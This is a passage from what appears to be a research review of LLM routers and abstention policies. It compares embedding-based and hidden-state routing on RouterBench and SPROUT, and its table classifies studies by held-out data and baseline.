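They then replaced the embedding with a hidden state, the activations that Qwen2.5-7B produces at the last token of the question in one of its layers. They held out each dataset in turn, on RouterBench and on a second collection called SPROUT. The score is the quality of the answer minus its weighted cost, averaged over 13 weights:

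| Method | RouterBench: embedding | RouterBench: hidden state | SPROUT: embedding | SPROUT: hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model in training | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.662 | 0.701 | 0.753 | 0.773 |
| Mix of training datasets | 0.701 | **0.716** | 0.760 | **0.777** |

The last method estimates how much a new question resembles each training dataset. If the estimate is 60% for one dataset and 40% for another, the router averages each model's results on the two datasets in those proportions and picks the model with the best average. It ignores individual neighbours, which may explain why it does better than routing that relies on them, even with the ordinary embedding.

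Searching with hidden states more often returned neighbours that required the same form of answer, such as a letter or a number, but this didn't fully explain the gain. Torti and colleagues chose which layer to use after exploring RouterBench, so the smaller gain on SPROUT is the more reliable estimate. They report that the results held across layers.

The finding can be reconciled with the earlier evidence that probes transfer poorly between tasks, because a probe predicts whether one model's answer is right, while a router predicts which of several models is likely to do better. A question's similarity to past questions can be enough to choose a model without being enough to tell whether that model's answer is right.

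### Whether the router results conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in study design. *LLMRouterBench* found that the choice of embedding had little effect on routers, even when a model with 22.7 million parameters replaced one with 7 billion, while Torti and colleagues found that the representation mattered a lot. *LLMRouterBench* compared semantic embeddings with each other on familiar datasets, where a router usually only needs to recognise the dataset. Torti and colleagues tested a different kind of representation on datasets that the router couldn't recognise.

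How much a router appears to add also depends on the baseline. Wei and colleagues compared their router with the largest model, which was not the best model for factual questions. Torti and colleagues used the single model that performed best on the training datasets, chosen separately for each cost weight, which is a fairer test of whether a router adds anything. *LLMRouterBench* chose its best single model using the test results, which makes the baseline slightly too strong.

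RouterDC lost about five points on Huang and colleagues' new datasets but was far behind the largest model on all three of Wei and colleagues' new datasets. The two experiments used different versions of RouterDC, different models and different tasks, so it's unclear which difference was responsible. The fact that one version of a router transfers doesn't mean that another version will.

### What each study held out

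The table classifies the studies by the standard in the previous section. It also includes three earlier studies, by Jiang and colleagues, by Khebour and Krishnaswamy, and by Li. "Questions" means the test used new questions from datasets also used in training.

| Study | Actions | Signals | Held out | Compared with a fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Answer, abstain | Answer probabilities, lengths | Dataset, mixed with familiar questions | Better, with the cutoff chosen in hindsight |
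| Terven and colleagues, selector | Answer, abstain | Question and proposed answer | Questions; dataset | Better on questions; no gain on the dataset |
| Terven and colleagues, retrained models | Answer, abstain | The model's own judgement | Questions; dataset | One of four better on questions; none on the dataset |
| Zeng and colleagues | Answer, abstain | The model's own judgement | Questions; datasets | Depends on the model and dataset |
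| *LLMRouterBench* | Choose a model | Mostly the question's embedding | Questions | Some better, several worse |
| Huang and colleagues | Choose a model | Question and image | Questions; datasets | Less accurate but cheaper than the strongest model on new datasets |
| Wei and colleagues | Choose a model | Question's embedding, cost preference | Questions; datasets, with MBPP close to a family | Better on average; slightly worse on MBPP |
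| Torti and colleagues | Choose a model | Embedding or hidden state | Questions; datasets | Better with hidden states |
| Li | Choose a model | Question's embedding | Questions; datasets | – |
| Jiang and colleagues | Answer, retrieve, escalate, abstain | Several, including confidence | Questions | Better on four of five benchmarks |
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | Answer, clarify | Dialogue and remaining objects | Questions | Better |

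Torti and colleagues call each source dataset a "family", but most of them aren't separate families by the definition used here. When they hold out ARC, for example, MMLU stays in training, and both consist of multiple-choice exam questions. In Wei and colleagues' test, MBPP comes closer to a held-out family because none of the five training datasets contains coding tasks. On MBPP, the router nearly matched the largest model.

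The policies in this table that could retrieve or clarify were tested only on new questions from familiar datasets. Those tested on new datasets either chose between answering and abstaining or picked a model. These results therefore can't show whether a policy would search and ask the user at the right times on an unfamiliar task.

OpenRouter is the only commercial product in these comparisons, and *LLMRouterBench* tested it on benchmark questions. None of these tests measures how well a policy handles real users who rephrase a question, ignore a request for clarification or stop using a system that abstains too often.
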